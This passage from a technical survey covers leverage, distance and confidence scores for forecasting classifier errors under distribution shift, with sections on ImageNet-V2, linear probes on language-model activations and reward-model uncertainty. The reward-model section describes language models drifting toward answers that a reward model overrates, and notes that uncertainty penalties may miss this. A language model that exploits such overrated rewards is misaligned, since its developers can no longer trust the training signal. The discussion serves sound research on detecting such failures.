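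Distance did better in *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of software that recognizes coughs in audio recordings. Among recordings the software had labeled as coughs, the Mahalanobis distance from known coughs identified the false ones with an AUROC of 0.86. But a sound that isn't a cough should lie far from the average cough, so this distance acts as a second cough classifier. The study also found that sounds labeled as non-coughs but unusually close to the known coughs could be coughs the software had missed. Leverage computed from all the training data, coughs and other sounds together, wouldn't measure how close a sound is to the coughs specifically.

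*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) reports that discarding images far from the training data raises accuracy on the rest. Discarding inputs by any score that ranks errors better than chance will usually do the same, so this result doesn't show that distance is more useful than confidence.

The argument for using distance from the training data to predict failures is stronger after a shift, because networks can remain confident on inputs unlike any they were trained on. But a fair test would compare how well leverage and confidence predict errors on labeled, shifted inputs. The CIFAR-10 experiments don't use shifted inputs, and most detection benchmarks don't measure errors on the classes the network knows.

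### Forecasting the error rate on a new dataset

When a linear regression model is correctly specified, the average of σ²(1 + h_0) over a batch forecasts the model's mean squared error on that batch. Forecasts for classifiers mostly use the network's outputs instead, and the main methods date from before 2025.

Difference of confidences starts from the accuracy on labeled validation data and subtracts the fall in average confidence between that data and the new data. If a network gets 90 percent of validation images right and its average confidence drops from 94 to 85 percent on the new images, the forecast is 81 percent. Average thresholded confidence finds the confidence level that 90 percent of the validation images exceed. If 78 percent of the new images exceed it, the forecast is 78 percent. Both methods assume that a drop in confidence means the same drop in accuracy after the shift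 as before it.

A third approach compares several models. When many networks' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on the original data, the points often fall on a straight line, as in the high-dimensional theory described earlier. Finding that line requires labels from the shifted data. However, the rate at which two networks give the same answer often follows nearly the same line, so an analyst can estimate the slope and intercept from agreement, without labels, and use them to predict accuracy on the shifted data. This method depends on both lines existing and coinciding.

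Projection norm, introduced in 2022, comes closest to the algebra of the hat matrix. The analyst labels the new inputs with the network's own predictions, trains a fresh copy on those labels, and measures how far the copy's parameters end up from those of a reference network. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that the resulting score correlates with the error, but that estimating accuracy from it takes a further step.

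In ordinary least squares, this score is zero whenever the new inputs determine all the coefficients, because refitting a line to its own predictions returns the same line, even if that line is badly wrong. With more parameters than new inputs, the minimum-norm refit recovers only the part of the coefficient vector b that lies in directions the new inputs span. The score is then the length of the missing part, which has no effect on predictions at the new inputs. Leverage instead measures how poorly the training inputs cover the directions that the new inputs use.

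*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve estimators that use only a network's predictions. The nuclear norm performed best overall. It is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, which has one row per image and one column per class, and it is high only when the predictions are both confident and spread across classes. With four images and two classes, the scaled norm is 1 if the network confidently assigns two images to each class, 0.71 if it confidently assigns all four to one class, and 0.5 if it gives both classes equal probability for every image.

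The table shows two tests. The first measures how well each estimator tracks one network's accuracy across many altered datasets. Its figure is the average R², the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight line fitted to the estimator's scores. The second measures how well each estimator ranks many networks on a single dataset, and its figures are rank correlations with true accuracy. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Optimal transport here measures how far the network's predictions must be moved to match a reference distribution over the classes.

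| Estimator | One network, many datasets | Many networks, ImageNet-V2 | Many networks, Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.863 | 0.709 | 0.192 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.865 | 0.988 | 0.046 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.111 |
| Optimal transport | 0.971 | 0.828 | 0.682 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | 0.939 | 0.772 |

Thresholded confidence ranks networks almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, but hardly at all on the hospital images. The high figures in the first column come mainly from artificial corruptions such as blur, applied at several strengths. The nuclear norm became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others, because varied predictions then no longer indicate accuracy.

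In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten forecasting methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The methods mostly did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations or a change in the mix of people photographed. Earlier studies relied heavily on corruptions, so they probably overstated how well the methods work.

Neither comparison includes leverage or any other distance from the training inputs. The closest measure in the second comparison is a dispersion score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes are in the features of the new data. It does not use the positions of the training data.

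Deng and colleagues explain that distances between datasets have lost favor because they are used on the assumption that a larger shift means a larger drop in accuracy, and this relation is often inconsistent. A new background can change an image's features a lot without making the object harder to recognize, while a small change near a class boundary can reverse the prediction. Combining distance with confidence may work better. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents a confidence-based tool for medical imaging. The methods its developers plan to add include a 2023 variant of thresholded confidence that also takes distance into account.

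Like leverage, all these forecasts miss a change in the labeling rule, because it leaves the network's outputs as they were.

### Overfitting or shift? The case of ImageNet-V2

A forecast of how much worse a network will do on new data is easier to interpret if the cause of the drop is known. Researchers disagree about the cause in one of the most-studied examples, ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues built this new test set for ImageNet in 2019, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Networks did considerably worse on it than on the original validation images.

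*Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) measured the accuracy of twelve well-known networks on the training images, the original validation images and the new test images. The table shows results for four of the networks.

| Network | Training | Validation | New test | Drop from validation to new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 73.2% | 56.6% | 43.5% | 13.1 points |
| GoogLeNet | 77.1% | 69.8% | 57.9% | 11.9 points |
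| ResNet-101 | 90.0% | 77.4% | 65.6% | 11.8 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.5% | 79.3% | 67.5% | 11.8 points |

Across the twelve networks, accuracy was 19.6 to 32.6 points lower on the new test set than on the training set. Rohlfs calls this whole gap overfitting. On this reading, accuracy drops from training to validation because the weights fit the training images too closely, and it drops another 11.8 to 13.6 points on the new test set because researchers chose architectures and settings that did well on the validation images.

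Recht and colleagues rejected the second explanation. They concluded that the new images are slightly harder than the old ones, which makes the drop a result of a shift. The two 2025 comparisons of forecasting methods also treat ImageNet-V2 as a shifted dataset and attribute the shift to how the images were collected.

The figures from the twelve networks fit this second reading better. If the drop came from years of tuning on the same validation images, later networks should lose more than early ones, but AlexNet, the oldest, loses 13.1 points and the much later ResNeXt-101 loses 11.8. Chance can't explain the drop either, since the standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 images is about half a point. Tuning could still be the cause if it affected AlexNet as much as the later networks.

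Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm, calibrated on artificially corrupted images, gave good forecasts of networks' accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The norm depends only on the network's outputs. If the new images came from the same distribution as the validation images, the outputs would be much the same on both, and the forecast would show almost no drop. The forecast instead tracks the lower accuracy, which also suggests that the images themselves differ.

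Leverage can help with only part of the gap. Leave-one-out residuals correct the first part, from training to validation, which is the ordinary optimism of training error. PRESS, calculated on the training images, would not include the effect of harder images. An analyst could compare the average leverage of the validation and new images, but equal averages wouldn't rule out a shift, because harder images may lie close to class boundaries without being far from the training data.

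### Linear probes on activations

Most tests on neural networks leave it unclear whether a poor result comes from leverage itself or from the approximations needed to compute it. Linear probes avoid this problem. A probe is a small linear model that predicts a property from a network's activations, such as whether a language model is reading a true statement. The network stays fixed, so changing a training label doesn't change the probe's inputs. A probe fitted by least squares, with labels coded as 0 and 1, has an exact hat matrix. Activations often have thousands of entries and labeled examples may be scarce, so the probe usually needs a ridge penalty and the analyst would use ridge leverage.

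Probes also fail under shift often enough to make a test worthwhile. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on the activations of Google's Gemini models performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) notes that probes can fail when a statement contains a negation or when the prompt format changes.

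Some of these failures should occur on inputs with high leverage. Suppose most true statements in the training set are affirmative and most false ones are negated. A probe may then rely partly on negation. A negated true statement combines features that rarely occurred together in training, like the input (1, −1) in the earlier example, so it would have high leverage and the probe would be likely to misclassify it.

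Other failures look like concept shift. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. A probe trained on other datasets did worse on a new one, and a probe trained on a different task did much worse still, especially for long answers. But probes trained directly on each dataset still worked, so the activations contained information about correctness, and the relation between the two appeared to have changed. Leverage can't detect that change, though it might show that a dataset is new.

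Ying and colleagues found a measure that predicts very accurately how a probe transfers. They train a second probe on labeled examples from the new data and compare its weights v with the weights u of the old probe:

similarity = u'Mv / √(u'Mu · v'Mv)

M is the covariance matrix of the new activations, so the similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the new data. Across several language models and 24 datasets, a linear fit on this similarity explained at least 93 percent of the variation in the old probe's AUROC. A linear fit on the ordinary cosine between the weights explained as little as 6 percent.

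They also explain why the line is nearly straight. Let s be the distance between the old probe's average outputs for the two classes, measured in within-class standard deviations. If the outputs are normally distributed within each class, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also equally common and the new probe separates them almost perfectly, the similarity is about s/√(4 + s²). At s = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. The AUROC and the similarity both level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

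The method requires labels from the new data, and an analyst who has those could measure the old probe's errors directly. Leverage can be computed without labels, but it contains no information about v. It weights directions by the inverse covariance of the training activations, so it can show that the training data hardly covered a direction, but not whether the old probe points the wrong way there. Ying and colleagues suggest estimating v without labels in future work, which would let their measure predict failures in advance.

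Not all probes deteriorate on shifted data. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a language model had attributed a fact in a text to the wrong entity. It fitted each probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information. Without refitting, the probes kept an average advantage of 0.100 over the model's own confidence.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether leverage identifies the inputs a probe gets wrong after a shift. A researcher could test this with little compute by fitting a ridge probe on one dataset, computing the leverage of every activation in another, and checking whether the probe's errors have higher leverage than its correct answers. The comparison should include the probe's margin, which is an activation's distance from the decision boundary, since confidence did better than distance from the training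 data in ordinary classifiers. The closest work is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), which calculates the Mahalanobis distance of activations from a trusted training set, but uses it to flag anomalous behavior of the language model and not the errors of a probe.

### Reward models

Reward models are a second case in which the final layer is linear. To train a language model on human preferences, developers first fit a reward model to pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The language model then learns to write answers with high predicted reward. This training itself shifts the data, because the language model moves towards answers unlike those in the original pairs, including some to which the reward model gives too high a reward.

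*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of measuring the uncertainty of reward models. One of them fits a linear layer to an embedding z, the vector of numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and answer. Its uncertainty is

u(z) = √(z'H^-1 z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)' + λI

Here z is a column vector, the sum runs over the training pairs, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers. H is a curvature matrix, not the hat matrix, and u² is a ridge leverage. Each row of the training data is the difference between two answers' embeddings, because the model learns only from comparisons.

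The method builds H from differences between paired answers but computes u for each answer alone, and it counts a comparison as confident only if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Suppose the first entry of z describes an answer's quality and the second describes the prompt, which both answers share. After 99 training pairs with difference (1, 0) and λ = 1, H has diagonal entries 100 and 1. For a new pair with embeddings (1, 5) and (0, 5), the difference has an uncertainty of 0.1, but each answer alone has an uncertainty of about 5. The intervals will almost certainly overlap, although the training data cover this comparison well. Using the leverage of the difference would avoid this.

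The study trained reward models on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The leverage-based method achieved the best ranking score in most settings, but it did worse than an ensemble of small networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. Its performance also depended strongly on the embeddings. It improved considerably when starting from a language model already trained to judge answers. With a general-purpose model, methods that adjusted the whole network did better than the leverage-based method.

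These results are encouraging, but the ranking score can improve through better predictions alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of leverage. The score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones, with weights that depend on accuracy. A model that is confident about every pair has no useful uncertainty, yet by the study's formula it would score 0.62 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.24 at 70 percent. Computing the AUROC of leverage as a predictor of the reward model's wrong choices would test directly whether leverage predicts failures.

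The study also leaves out the shift that matters most for this application, because it deliberately evaluates the uncertainty estimates on fixed answers and not while a language model is being trained. Other researchers have used uncertainty to penalize doubtful rewards during training, assuming that the answers a reward model overrates are also the ones it is uncertain about. This assumption could fail if, for example, the original pairs systematically favored long answers. The reward model would then overrate long answers, but they would lie in the middle of the training data and have low leverage, so the penalty would hardly apply.
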